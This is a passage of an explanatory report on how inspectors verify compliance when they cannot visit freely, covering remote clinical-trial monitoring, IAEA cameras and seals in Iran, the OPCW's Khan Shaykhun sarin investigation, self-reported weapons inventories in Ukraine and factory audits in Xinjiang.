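Sixty clean draws show that a defect rate of 5% or more is unlikely, because a plant with that rate would produce 60 clean draws less than 5% of the time. The plant could still have defects at a lower rate, or defects that the inspector would not have recognized.

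### How remote checks have compared with work on site

Clinical trials allow fairly direct comparisons of remote and on-site checking, because monitors do the same well-defined task either way. In source-data verification, a monitor checks the values that a hospital reported to the trial against the patient's medical record. *Remote Source Document Verification in Two National Clinical Trials Networks* (Mealer, Kittelson and colleagues, 2013) randomly assigned 32 trial patients at five American hospitals to remote or on-site verification. The remote monitors logged in to the hospitals' record systems, so hospital staff did not choose which pages the monitors saw.

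In the adult network, the remote monitor could not locate 14 of 2,965 values (0.47%). On site, the monitor needed the local coordinator's help with 3 of 2,608 (0.12%). In a smaller children's network, the monitors found every value by both methods. Remote work took slightly longer, at 0.50 minutes per adult value compared with 0.39 on site, mainly because monitors had to wait for coordinators to answer questions. The difference was not statistically significant, and the times exclude travel.

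These percentages measure whether a monitor could find a value, which is easier than judging it correctly. In the adult results, reported values differed from the medical record in 10.8% of remote checks and 10.0% of on-site checks, so the remote monitor was not obviously overlooking discrepancies. But the two groups contained different patients, and the monitor rechecked on site only the values that had been impossible to verify remotely, so the study doesn't show how many errors the remote monitor missed. The study also covered routine monitoring of cooperative hospitals, where nobody was trying to deceive the monitor.

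Yamada, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring and potential benefits*, studied remote monitoring of eight patients in a Japanese trial of a treatment for a blocked artery in the eye. Hospital staff photographed source documents from an agreed list and uploaded the pictures for a remote monitor. The monitor later visited and checked everything again against the originals. Of 4,645 data points, the researchers had classed 973 as critical, and 53 of those contained errors. All 53 could be detected from the photographs, while a data manager who saw only the reported values could have detected 19.

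"Detectable" here means that the evidence was in a photograph, whether or not the monitor noticed it. The researchers also drew up the list so that the photographs would cover every critical data point, which makes a perfect score much less surprising. The authors' listed affiliations include the company that developed the photo system. The comparison with the data manager is more informative because it suggests that someone who never saw the source documents could not have detected most of the critical errors.

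In the same study, cooperative staff uploaded 1,237 photographs and failed to upload 29 that were on the list. The remote monitor noticed 28 of the 29 omissions, presumably because the list showed which photographs to expect. Staff also put 39 photographs in the wrong patient's folder, and the monitor caught all of them. An agreed list is a good way to catch accidental omissions. It would be less effective against someone who sent a plausible substitute, which the staff in this trial had no reason to do.

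Staff took an average of 26.5 minutes per patient visit to upload the photographs. The plan allowed two weeks after most visits, but the median delay was 80 days, long enough for someone to rewrite a paper record. The Australasian network in *Conducting clinical trials during the COVID-19 pandemic* decided against asking hospitals to scan redacted records because of the labour and the risk to patients' privacy. Early in the pandemic, guidance from Estonia, Norway and the Netherlands also discouraged remote source-data verification, according to the systematic review *Guidance on the Conduct of Clinical Research within OECD Countries*.

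The wider evidence is limited. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, found two studies of new ways to verify source data, one of them remote. Both reported little difference from full verification, but Cochrane rated the certainty of this evidence as low or very low. One study of central monitoring, in which staff look for problems in the reported data from a distance, had a less favourable result. Kim and colleagues (2021) reviewed three cancer trials with 74 patients at a single site and found that checking the source documents revealed more problems than central monitoring, according to *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, a table of such studies. This is consistent with the experience of the data manager in Japan.

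Financial auditors have tested cameras on a simpler task, counting livestock. At a cattle feedlot and a sheep ranch, a drone and counting software cut the time for a count from 681 hours to 19, with some of the timing extrapolated from a sample. The error rate fell from 0.15% to 0.03%. At certain times of day, however, the software would probably have counted shadows as cattle. A count also does not establish what each animal is worth. The ranchers were helping with the test and had no reason to hide animals or borrow a neighbour's.

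The drone result is weak evidence about video tours, because the people counting were at the site and flew the drone themselves. The drone gave them a better instrument that they controlled. The accounting firm PwC makes a similar case for its drone service for measuring stockpiles. Traditionally, an auditor walks the site and watches the client count. PwC's auditors use a drone to collect a full set of measurements while the client makes its own count, then compare the two. If the client flew the only drone and sent in the footage, the auditor would again be checking the client's own evidence.

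For inspections of whole organizations, the evidence is mostly testimony. In April 2020 Finland's nuclear regulator spent three days remotely inspecting the main contractor for the planned Hanhikivi power plant. According to World Nuclear News, the regulator said it had been able to assess the contractor's project and quality management and confirm whether the contractor was following national requirements. Management processes suit remote inspection because most of the evidence is in documents and interviews. Leonid Letchford of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, called remote inspections "invaluable", but the inspected contractor was a Rosatom subsidiary. He also said that remote inspection still needed acceptance criteria and a clearer legal status. World Nuclear News did not report any repeat inspection on site to check what the remote one had missed.

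Nobody has measured how well remote checks detect deliberate deception, so it is sensible to avoid using them where deception is likely. The FDA tries to do this. For plants named in a pending application, it considers a remote evaluation only if it has no concerns about data integrity (whether records are complete and truthful) that would require an inspection. For changes to an approved drug, the plant must also have an acceptable inspection history. The weakness of this rule is that it relies on someone having already noticed a problem. A plant that has falsified its records without being caught will have a good history and no known concerns, so it will look suitable for a video tour.

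## Cameras, seals and sensors left on site

A video tour shows a site on one day, through a camera the inspected party holds. An inspector who can visit only occasionally may get a longer record by leaving equipment behind. The IAEA does this at nuclear sites around the world as part of its safeguards, the checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Between visits, it uses cameras, seals or sensors to try to preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nothing has changed since the last visit.

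### From one visit to the next

The record starts with inspectors on site, who count and measure the nuclear material and compare the results with the operator's accounts to establish a baseline. When a power plant refuels, they watch the operator open the reactor core, then verify the new core and the arrangement of the spent fuel pool, according to the Stimson Center (2020), a research institute in Washington. At a large facility, this stocktaking can take ten or more inspectors one to two weeks.

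The inspectors then seal whatever does not need to move. A seal is a tag or loop with unique markings, designed so that nobody can open and reclose it without leaving a trace. Cameras cover the areas where material must move, and other sensors measure things such as radiation levels or the flow of gas through a pipe. In 2020 the agency was using nearly 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

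All this equipment sits in buildings that the inspected party controls, so the inspector needs assurance that the data are genuine. A camera can sign each image with a secret key kept inside a tamper-evident housing, much as hardware attestation does for software. If someone edits an image, its signature no longer matches, and numbering the images reveals any that are missing. But the signature proves only that the camera took the picture. Someone could still stage a false scene in front of the lens, so the inspector needs to check the images, like a video tour, against another instrument.

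Some equipment sends its data straight to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, so the agency can learn of a problem quickly. Some states do not allow this because they have security concerns about sending such data across their borders, and inspectors then have to collect the recordings in person. Until they do, the agency cannot see what was recorded, and if the visit is late, the equipment needs enough memory and power to keep recording.

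When inspectors return, they check the seals, review the recordings and remeasure some of the material. If everything is in order, they can still rely on most of the earlier measurements instead of repeating the whole stocktaking.

### What a broken seal or a gap shows

A broken seal shows that something disturbed it, but not whether the cause was a theft, a fire or a forklift accident. Inspectors respond by measuring whatever was behind it. If a container held 20 kilograms of uranium at the last visit and still holds the same 20 kilograms, none is missing. A thief could also cut through the back of the container and leave the seal intact, so inspectors may want a camera on the container as well.

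How much a gap in a recording matters depends on what could have happened during it. A six-hour gap matters little if the room holds only fuel assemblies, which can't be moved without a crane and a heavily shielded container, and a radiation sensor at the door registered nothing. A year-long gap in a workshop that makes small machine parts is much worse, because inspectors can count the parts still in the building but not the ones the workshop made and sent elsewhere.

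Like a refused visit, a gap is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing, because innocent parties have them too.

### Safeguards during the pandemic

COVID-19 tested this system under a mostly neutral restriction on access. The IAEA (2021) reported that more than 1,600 data streams from safeguards equipment in 31 states and Taiwan kept reaching Vienna between March and November 2020. The agency relied more on these streams where visits were late, but it also had to postpone much of its planned equipment maintenance.

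The IAEA kept sending inspectors as well as using instruments. Over the same nine months it carried out 1,680 inspections and visited roughly as many nuclear facilities as in 2019, whereas the FDA's inspections fell by more than half in fiscal year 2020. To keep travelling, IAEA staff drove across several borders, set off without a confirmed way home, and spent a total of 1,884 days in quarantine outside Austria. The agency also chartered aircraft for the first time, helped by €3.93 million in extra contributions from governments and the European Commission. By December 2021 the charters had carried more than 220 staff to and from 12 states, according to *Implementation of IAEA safeguards during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Derrough, 2021).

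Staff who already lived near the sites avoided some of these problems. The agency's regional offices in Tokyo and Toronto helped it carry out 130 inspections in Japan and Canada. These were about 8% of all inspections in the period, compared with about 24% normally, so the offices probably could not cover the usual work there on their own.

The agency called the disruption of its surprise inspections its most significant challenge of 2020, and drew up substitute measures for each affected state. Whitlock and colleagues describe a common framework that staff used to assess the affected cases consistently and recommend alternatives. Such a framework makes the choices less arbitrary, but additional announced visits can't restore the deterrent effect of a surprise inspection.

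States also had some control over the restrictions. Some governments waived quarantine for inspectors who tested negative, and some suspended access to facilities, which Derrough lists among the causes of extra work for the agency.

The agency maintained that its conclusions for 2020 were as sound as usual. According to the IAEA's account of that year's results, it drew conclusions for 183 of the 184 states with safeguards agreements. The exception was North Korea, where it did no safeguards work. Grossi, its director general, said it had performed all of its "most time-critical" work in the field, while Derrough says it did most of the time-critical work. Both can be true, because the agency itself decided which tasks were most time-critical.

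The claim is plausible, given how many inspections went ahead. But it is the agency's assessment of its own performance, and the agency would have reached the same conclusions if it had missed a diversion. The pandemic is better evidence that a determined agency can keep its inspectors travelling than that cameras can replace them. Porter's *Safeguards during COVID-19* reports that the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2021, a return to the rising trend from before the pandemic.

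### Recordings the agency could not view

In Iran, the government imposed most of the restrictions on inspectors' access. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement required. In February 2021 it stopped implementing these extra measures. Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency then reached what IAEA (2022) called a temporary technical understanding. The extra monitoring equipment would keep running and its data would stay in Iran under seal, and the agency could recover the data if Iran returned to the 2015 agreement.

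This arrangement was better than switching the cameras off, because the agency might still be able to reconstruct events later. But it gave the agency no timely warning, and it left Iran holding the recordings, which it could use as leverage in negotiations.

A workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, showed how easily such a record can be lost. Iran removed the four cameras there in June 2021 and said a drone attack had damaged them. When inspectors examined the equipment in September, one camera's data storage unit was missing, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group. Later that month, Iran's nuclear chief described the removal as a response to world powers breaking their commitments (Karimi and Debre, *Iran’s nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras*). An attack may well have destroyed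 the camera, but it does not explain why Iran refused for months to let the agency replace the cameras.

Iran agreed to new cameras in December 2021. The next month it told the agency that it would make some of the parts in Esfahan instead, according to a Reuters report carried by Sawt Beirut International (2022). The agency had to adjust its equipment again, because monitoring a workshop is not enough if production can move.

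In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board of Governors censured Iran, the Iranian government demanded that the agency remove the additional equipment. The IAEA (2022) reported that it took down 27 cameras, a device that measured enrichment at the Natanz plant and another that measured flow at a heavy water plant. Grossi said about 40 other cameras would stay in use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

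Recovering the stored recordings would not have been enough. They covered more than 15 months, so 27 cameras running throughout would have produced over 12,000 days of footage. According to The Jewish Press (2022), Grossi said the agency would also have to establish whether the data were complete and accurate, and that considerable challenges would remain even then.

In May 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could still count the centrifuges in Iran's enrichment plants and measure the declared uranium, but it did not know how many other centrifuges Iran had made. Inspectors were still visiting the plants, where they had verified more than 20,000 installed centrifuges, according to *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) by Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on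 inspections* (2025) is therefore a little too broad when it says that by May 2025 the agency had acknowledged that it no longer had continuity of knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme.

### After the strikes of June 2025

The International Atomic Energy Agency lost track of Iran's enriched uranium in June 2025. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped verification when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

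The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, puts Iran's enriched uranium on the day the attacks began at 9,874.9 kilograms. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60% uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of the 60% material. A year later, the agency could provide no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the whole stockpile.

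The restriction was neutral at first, but it became at least partly imposed on 2 July 2025, when Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement signed in Cairo that September set out how inspections would resume. Iran admitted inspectors to several undamaged sites but declared the agreement void in November. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the complex, and Iran replied that it had come under illegal attack. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and the agency once more stopped its work there.

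The agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, shows almost no improvement. Grossi wrote that the agency could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors worked at the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September and October, but Iran refused them access to every other facility where the agency had given notice of an inspection, according to Tabnak's Persian text of the report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Tabnak, an Iranian news site, correctly notes that the agency's inability to verify the material does not prove that Iran diverted it to weapons.

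Each side blames the other for the gap. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board on 19 November that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Iran's ambassador replied that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

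Iran reported attacks on Bushehr in March and April 2026 but hosted inspectors there in early June, which is evidence against its claim that normal inspections are impracticable. The greater danger of entering a bombed enrichment plant does not explain why Iran also refuses inspections at undamaged sites such as the Tehran research reactor. Its fear that inspections would help its enemies choose targets is harder to dismiss. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their strikes, and in November the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Such a government would have reason to hide its uranium whether or not it meant to build a bomb, so the refusal is weaker evidence of diversion than it would be in peacetime.

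### Building a new baseline

New cameras would record only what happens after they are installed. If inspectors put one outside a sealed tunnel at Isfahan and nothing moved for a year, the recording would look the same whether the tunnel held uranium or was empty, so somebody would first have to go in and measure what is there.

To account for the uranium, inspectors would first need a report from Iran, whose safeguards agreement requires it to report without delay on the condition and location of material affected by an event such as an attack. They would compare that report with their own records from just before the strikes, which include a count of tagged storage cylinders by quantity and enrichment level. They would then find the cylinders, check the tags and measure the contents. Rauf estimates that the uranium enriched to 60% fits in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and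 12 centimetres across. If Iran had moved them intact, inspectors could confirm them fairly quickly, but cylinders of that size are also easy to hide.

Material that the bombing scattered would take much longer to account for. Inspectors would face unexploded ordnance, toxic uranium compounds and rubble mixed with equipment and records. Rauf proposes that agency teams help Iran to recover the material and sort it by composition and enrichment. The result would have to fit a simple balance:

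expected stock = last verified stock + production since − known removals and losses

In a hypothetical case, inspectors recover 400 of the 440.9 kilograms, and Iran says the bombing destroyed the rest. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports Grossi's statement that the full amount could be enough for as many as ten bombs. At that rate, the missing 40.9 kilograms would be nearly enough for one. Residue in the rubble might support Iran's explanation, but probably not precisely enough to account for every kilogram.

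Centrifuges would be harder still, because the agency has had no access to the workshops that make them since February 2021. It would need extensive manufacturing records to establish a new baseline, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a Washington think tank that studies nuclear programmes. Inspectors could compare the materials each workshop bought with the parts it recorded making, and those parts with the machines they could find, including wreckage. But Iran would supply most of these records, and it could have made centrifuges that appear in none of them. Inspectors could be left with a range of plausible totals, less reliable than a count based on continuous monitoring. A future agreement would need more frequent inspections, or access to more places, to make up for that uncertainty.

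### Places without instruments

Critics object that even perfect instruments cover only the places where a state has allowed them. *As Coronavirus Hinders the IAEA, Who Will Monitor Iran's Nuclear Program?* (2020), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, made this case at the start of the pandemic. One of its two authors had headed Israel's National Security Council. The paper argued that remote monitoring could not resolve the agency's questions about suspected undeclared sites or replace visits to places where Iran made centrifuges. It was right about the undeclared sites. Between 2019 and 2020, inspectors visited three of them and took samples that showed traces of past nuclear work, which no camera at a declared plant could have found.

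The paper also called for Iran to halt all its nuclear activities until inspectors could work normally. Verifying the halt would still have required monitoring.

The agency's own conclusions reflect the limit the critics describe. For 2020, it found that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 72 states with comprehensive agreements. For another 103 such states, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Sensors at AI data centres would likewise cover only the sites that someone had identified.

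Iran has declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the agency has never inspected, so there is no earlier baseline to restore. Inspectors had planned to go there on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains uranium, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

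Satellite images cover some of the places without instruments. The Washington think tank CSIS compared images from June and September 2025 and found that Iran had built a security wall at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. Such images can reveal construction and traffic but not what is underground. In *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026), the Institute for Science and International Security criticizes the IAEA for leaving Pickaxe Mountain and other possible storage sites out of its June report. More disclosure would help governments judge the risk, but naming a suspected storage site during a war could make it a target.

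The best reply to the critics is that instruments free inspectors for work that only people can do. A camera can record a storage hall all year, which leaves inspectors more time to visit places they know less about. Evidence from the pandemic modestly supports this. In 2020 the agency relied more on remote data and also made more "complementary access" visits, which can take inspectors beyond the usual declared facilities. But it cautioned that its nine-month figures were not comparable with those for the same period of 2019.

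This benefit also depends on the state letting the freed inspectors go elsewhere. The right to complementary access comes from an additional protocol to a state's safeguards agreement. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, and the agency has made no complementary access visits there since.

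## Relying on other people at the site

Where there are no cameras or seals, an inspector who can't visit may have to rely on proxy inspection, in which people already at the site observe, keep records or take samples. The proxy may be a hired local monitor, a partner organization's employee, a witness or even the inspected party. The inspector has to work out whether the proxy's material is genuine and whether the proxy left anything out.

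### From the site to the laboratory

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, had to rely on other people at the site in Syria in 2017. Its fact-finding team was investigating a suspected gas attack on Khan Shaykhun, a north-western town that the government did not control. The team's report, OPCW (2017), describes the procedure in detail.

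The team first had to find witnesses, and whoever introduces witnesses can influence which ones the team meets. Inspectors would ideally look for witnesses at the site, but the team found most of them through organizations working in opposition territory, including the Syrian Civil Defence, also known as the White Helmets. The Syrian government put forward two others. Inspectors can reduce this influence by using several introducers, or by choosing some witnesses on criteria that the introducers do not control. The team used such a criterion when it chose two hospital patients to interview because their blood had tested positive.

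A proxy who takes samples also needs instructions. The team could not choose the sampling points, so it asked suppliers to support their samples with photographs, video and testimony. Supporting evidence requested afterwards can't make up for a poorly chosen sample. The people who collected five pieces of clothing from a medical facility took whatever was available, and the laboratories found almost nothing on the clothing.

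Once an item arrives, the inspector has to maintain the chain of custody, the record of who held it from collection to analysis. OPCW staff photographed and sealed each sample on receipt, then kept it in their possession or under a tamper-proof seal. At each handover they checked the seals and paperwork before anyone signed a receipt. The OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands split most of the samples and sent them to two other laboratories, so that the findings did not depend on a single analyst. The team locked memory cards before viewing the files on them, and worked from copies.

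These precautions begin only when the inspector receives the item. Samples from the site reached the team between one week and two months after the attack, and the OPCW acknowledged that it could not fully verify who had handled them before then. It therefore graded first-hand testimony and body samples taken in front of the team as primary evidence, samples and photographs that witnesses supplied with good supporting material as secondary, and information from governments and poorly supported samples as tertiary.

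The inspector then compares the evidence and checks that seemingly separate accounts don't all come from the same source. If five people describe an explosion because they all watched the same video, their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the video itself.

Witnesses may also need protection. Many in the Syrian case feared that their details would leak, so the team gave each witness a number and kept the list of names secure. Anonymity makes people more willing to talk, but outsiders then find it harder to judge whether a witness was at the scene or had a grudge. Courts have a similar problem when a witness testifies anonymously.

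### Khan Shaykhun

The attack on 4 April 2017 killed about 100 people and injured at least 200. An advance team left within a day for a neighbouring country whose hospitals had taken in casualties. On 5 April it watched pathologists take samples from three bodies. Three days later, it watched hospital staff draw blood from ten patients into vials the team had supplied.

All three bodies and seven of the ten patients tested positive for the nerve agent sarin or a very similar substance. One of the three patients who tested negative appeared to have ordinary physical injuries, which is some evidence that the test could distinguish nerve agent victims from other patients. Inspectors watched the patients' blood being drawn, so a proxy could not easily have faked the results, though one could still have lied about where the patients had been.

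The team also received blood that medical staff had taken from 14 people without inspectors present. Eleven of these samples tested positive. Two of the 11 were labelled with the names of people whose blood the team had also drawn itself. DNA analysis confirmed that the two samples under each name came from the same person, and the team's own samples from both people also tested positive.

This worked as a spot check on the suppliers, who probably didn't know which samples the team would be able to compare, but it covered only two of the 11 samples. If three of the 11 had been false, two picked at random would both have been genuine about half the time. The OPCW relied on medical records and testimony to support the other nine, and it set aside three results it considered inconclusive.

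The Syrian Civil Defence and the Syrian government each provided soil from the crater where the gas was apparently released, and both sets of samples contained sarin. The government said an unnamed volunteer had collected its samples. The matching results helped ease concern about custody, according to the Century Foundation, an American think tank. It also reports that Russia's representative to the OPCW accepted that someone had used sarin or a similar agent. However, each side could accept that result and still blame the other.

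The fact-finding team concluded that someone had used sarin as a weapon, but it could not establish how the sarin was released. It had no mandate to say who was responsible. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the United Nations, had that task, and in October 2017 it held the Syrian government responsible.

The Mechanism had also stayed away from the town, but it looked for evidence that did not depend on either side's word. Its head, Edmond Mulet, described this evidence at the UN Security Council's *8090th meeting* (2017). Forensic institutes authenticated videos from two separate sources that showed explosions across the town that morning, with aircraft audible in the background. Satellite images dated the crater to 4 April. According to the Syrian government's own information, its aircraft were in the immediate vicinity at the time.

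The Mechanism also had laboratories compare the sarin with chemicals the OPCW had collected from Syria's stockpile in 2014. The samples from Khan Shaykhun matched the stockpile's DF, a chemical needed to make sarin. The people who supplied the soil had no part in collecting the stockpile samples, so this comparison was much harder to rig than a witness statement.

Mulet said the Mechanism had not established with certainty which type of aircraft dropped the bomb or whether it had taken off from the Shayrat airbase. UN News' *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* (2017) reports that experts thought an aerial bomb had most likely made the crater but could not rule out other causes.

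### Russia's objections and the answers

Russia, Syria's ally, called the work a "superficial remote investigation". In *Letter dated 31 October 2017* (Nebenzia, 2017), its ambassador to the UN objected that investigators had refused to visit the town despite security guarantees, accepted evidence without a proper chain of custody and relied on the opposition and organizations linked to it.

Mulet conceded that a visit might have been valuable but said it was too dangerous. The Nusra Front, a terrorist group, controlled the town. The UN's security department had warned of artillery fire and repeated air strikes, and advised that no arrangement with the armed groups there would remove the risk entirely. The fact-finding team had argued that a site loses value as evidence over time, especially if nobody controls access to it. By October, soil from the crater would have been hard to interpret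 even if inspectors had dug it up themselves.

The custody objection is strong for the metal fragments. Unidentified people had removed metal from the crater, so someone could have brought the fragments from elsewhere, as Nebenzia suggested. The objection is much weaker for the blood samples, because the team had watched hospital staff take them. But those samples showed only that people had been exposed to sarin. The results would have been the same if rebels had released it on the ground, as Russia and Syria suspected, so blaming the Syrian government required other evidence.

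Nebenzia also explained the chemical match by arguing that others could have copied the formulas Syria described in its 2013 declaration to the OPCW. This is possible in principle, but they would have needed to reproduce the chemical traces found in the actual stockpile and make enough sarin to kill about 100 people. The match is therefore good evidence of a link to Syria's programme, but it does not prove who released the gas.

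His best specific point concerned the hospital records. Of 247 admissions with symptoms of sarin poisoning, 57 had recorded times earlier than the attack. He said the Mechanism had simply assumed that staff kept poor records in the chaos. That explanation would be easier to believe for a few admissions than for almost a quarter of them. Mulet told the Security Council that investigators had scrutinized the irregularities and did not think they changed the conclusion. Staff treating a mass poisoning may well have written the times down later and got them wrong, but without a way to confirm that, investigators should give the admission times little weight in either direction.

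Russia also faulted the Mechanism for visiting the Shayrat airbase without taking samples. Mulet replied that the base covers about 10 square kilometres, and that investigators probably could not have found traces of a single chemical bomb without knowing where to look. Nebenzia said the possible storage places were already known. Sampling those places would have been worth the modest effort, although a negative result would not have cleared the Syrian government.

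Russia then cast three consecutive vetoes to end the Mechanism, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism*. A later OPCW team assigned to identify those responsible had the same difficulty, because Syria did not give it access to the sites it was investigating or to people and information in the country. OPCW (2020) says the team based its conclusions on how well all the pieces of information fitted together and supported one another.

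Investigators can also issue a weaker finding when the evidence is weaker. The fact-finding team said that sarin had more than likely been used in another alleged attack, at Ltamenah on 30 March 2017, but that it could not be certain.

### Weapons sent to Ukraine

In Syria, investigators could compare sources that opposed each other. The United States had fewer independent sources for tracking the weapons it sent to Ukraine. American rules require extra checks on items that would be especially damaging in the wrong hands, such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and night-vision devices. Someone has to record each item by serial number within 90 days and again every year.

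The US embassy in Kyiv closed in February 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion, and American staff did not resume even limited weapons counts inside Ukraine until October. That December, the Defense Department began allowing countries in hostile environments to report their own inventories. Ukrainian forces counted their weapons, sometimes with barcode scanners, and sent the results to the embassy's defence office. American staff compared the results with the department's database.

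The department's inspector general followed the results. An overdue inventory means that nobody recorded the item in time, not necessarily that the item is missing.

| Date | Value of items needing extra checks | Value with overdue inventories | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2023 | $1.699 billion | $1.005 billion | 59% |
| 31 May 2024 | $2.61 billion | $200 million | 8% |

The first row comes from DoD Inspector General (2024) and the second from the DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). The follow-up gives the overdue share in May 2024 as 12%. This is probably a share of items rather than value, since $200 million is about 8% of $2.61 billion. The backlog was already shrinking before the first date in the table, falling by 27% between February and June 2023, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon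 fell short in tracking $1 billion in Ukraine aid, IG finds* (2024).

Only part of this large improvement in record-keeping came from people finding and counting weapons. When Ukraine reported an item as fired, lost or destroyed, American staff marked it inactive and removed it from the overdue list. Ukrainian reports for the first quarter of 2024 cut the number of Javelin anti-tank missiles with no inventory information by 80%. A fired missile can't be counted, so the United States often had to take Ukraine's word for what had happened to it.

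Many of the oldest gaps in the records will probably never close. About two-thirds of the items still overdue for inventory in April 2024 had entered Ukraine in 2022, and 91% of those had never been inventoried. The DoD Inspector General judged that Ukrainian forces had probably fired or lost many of them before they began recording firings and losses by serial number. That explanation is reasonable, but nobody can now check it for each missile.

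Ukraine's reports also contained errors. Ukraine listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or fired, then reported that it still had them. These seem to be honest mistakes, since someone hiding a theft would have little reason to report later that the weapon was still there. American staff found them by comparing Ukrainian reports with one another. This method can expose carelessness, but it would miss a false entry repeated consistently.

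A stronger check is to compare the report with the sender's records. When the US military supplied serial numbers before shipment, American staff could tell whether an item was missing from a Ukrainian report. In a sample of 141 items sent directly by the United States, staff had added 137 to the database within 45 days. Weapons that other countries passed on to Ukraine were much harder to track. In a sample of 175 of these, 52 had no inventory data, and only one of the 50 Stinger missiles had a recorded initial inventory. In one case, a batch appeared in Ukraine's database although an American official in the donor country believed it had never been sent.

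Ukraine probably had only a moderate motive to mislead. It needed its missiles for the war and wanted to reassure the country supplying them. But a soldier who had lost a launcher through carelessness might report that shelling had destroyed it. American officials could ask to see randomly chosen launchers over live video, though that would not help with missiles already fired. The inspector general consulted 13 American defence offices in other countries, and 11 thought self-reporting could also help in peacetime. The inspector general noted that the offices would still need to visit storage sites and verify some of the weapons themselves.

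### Factory audits in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in western China, auditors could sometimes enter a factory but could not rely on what workers told them. The Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims there and has moved others into jobs through state labour programmes. It denies using forced labour. Western brands had long hired firms to audit conditions at their suppliers, and these audits depend heavily on private interviews with workers.

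In September 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that five auditing organizations, including Bureau Veritas of France and TÜV SÜD of Germany, would no longer carry out labour audits in Xinjiang. In July the US government had warned companies that auditors had reportedly been detained or threatened, and that some might have to use government interpreters. It also said that surveillance and fear made interviews with workers unreliable. Workers could be punished for complaining, so they might praise a factory out of fear.

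Such interviews provide little evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a factory uses forced labour. If workers can speak freely, the chance that at least one would reveal it might be 80%. A round of interviews without complaints would then lower the auditor's estimate from 30% to about 8%. If fear reduces the chance of a worker revealing it to 2%, the same interviews leave the estimate at almost 30%. A customer could not tell from the certificate whether workers had been free to speak.

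Refusing to issue a finding is then the accurate result, and it doesn't accuse the factory of anything. Financial auditors formally issue a "disclaimer of opinion" when they cannot get enough evidence and the effects of any undetected misstatements could be serious and widespread. A labour auditor could likewise report that the fire exits were clear and the payroll complete, but that no conclusion about forced labour was possible. However, a brand might quote the reassuring part and leave out the rest, which is a good reason for a firm to withdraw completely.

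When auditors withdraw, workers lose a visitor who might have noticed a problem. That is a good reason to stay where auditors can protect anyone who speaks up. Elsewhere, interviews may endanger workers without producing useful evidence.

In December 2023 Volkswagen announced that an audit of its jointly owned plant in Urumqi, the regional capital, by the consultancy Löning had found no indications of forced labour among the plant's employees. Markus Löning, who ran the consultancy, acknowledged to the Financial Times that workers could not have reported forced labour in an interview even if they had known of it. His staff publicly distanced themselves from the project. Adrian Zenz, a researcher who studies Xinjiang, later argued that the audit fell short of the international standard on which it was based. The documents it reviewed could still provide some evidence about pay and hours, but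 they were a poor basis for reassuring the public about coercion.

When auditors refuse to do an audit, someone else also has to decide what happens to the goods. Since June 2022, American law has presumed that anything made in Xinjiang involves forced labour unless the importer provides clear and convincing evidence that it does not. As with the penalty for refusing a drug inspection, this means a factory gains nothing by being impossible to check, but a factory that does not use forced labour may have no way to prove it.

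### Motives and independent evidence

The quality of a proxy's evidence depends on who had reason to mislead the inspector and whether anything outside that person's control could expose a lie.

| Case | Who had reason to mislead | Independent evidence | Finding it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Shaykhun | The Syrian government and the opposition, each to blame the other | Blood drawn in front of inspectors, satellite images, stockpile samples | A firm finding on sarin and a less certain one on responsibility |
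| Ukraine | Ukrainian units, to hide careless losses | US shipping records for most direct deliveries, little about what happened afterwards | A fairly good count of deliveries and a provisional count of what remained |
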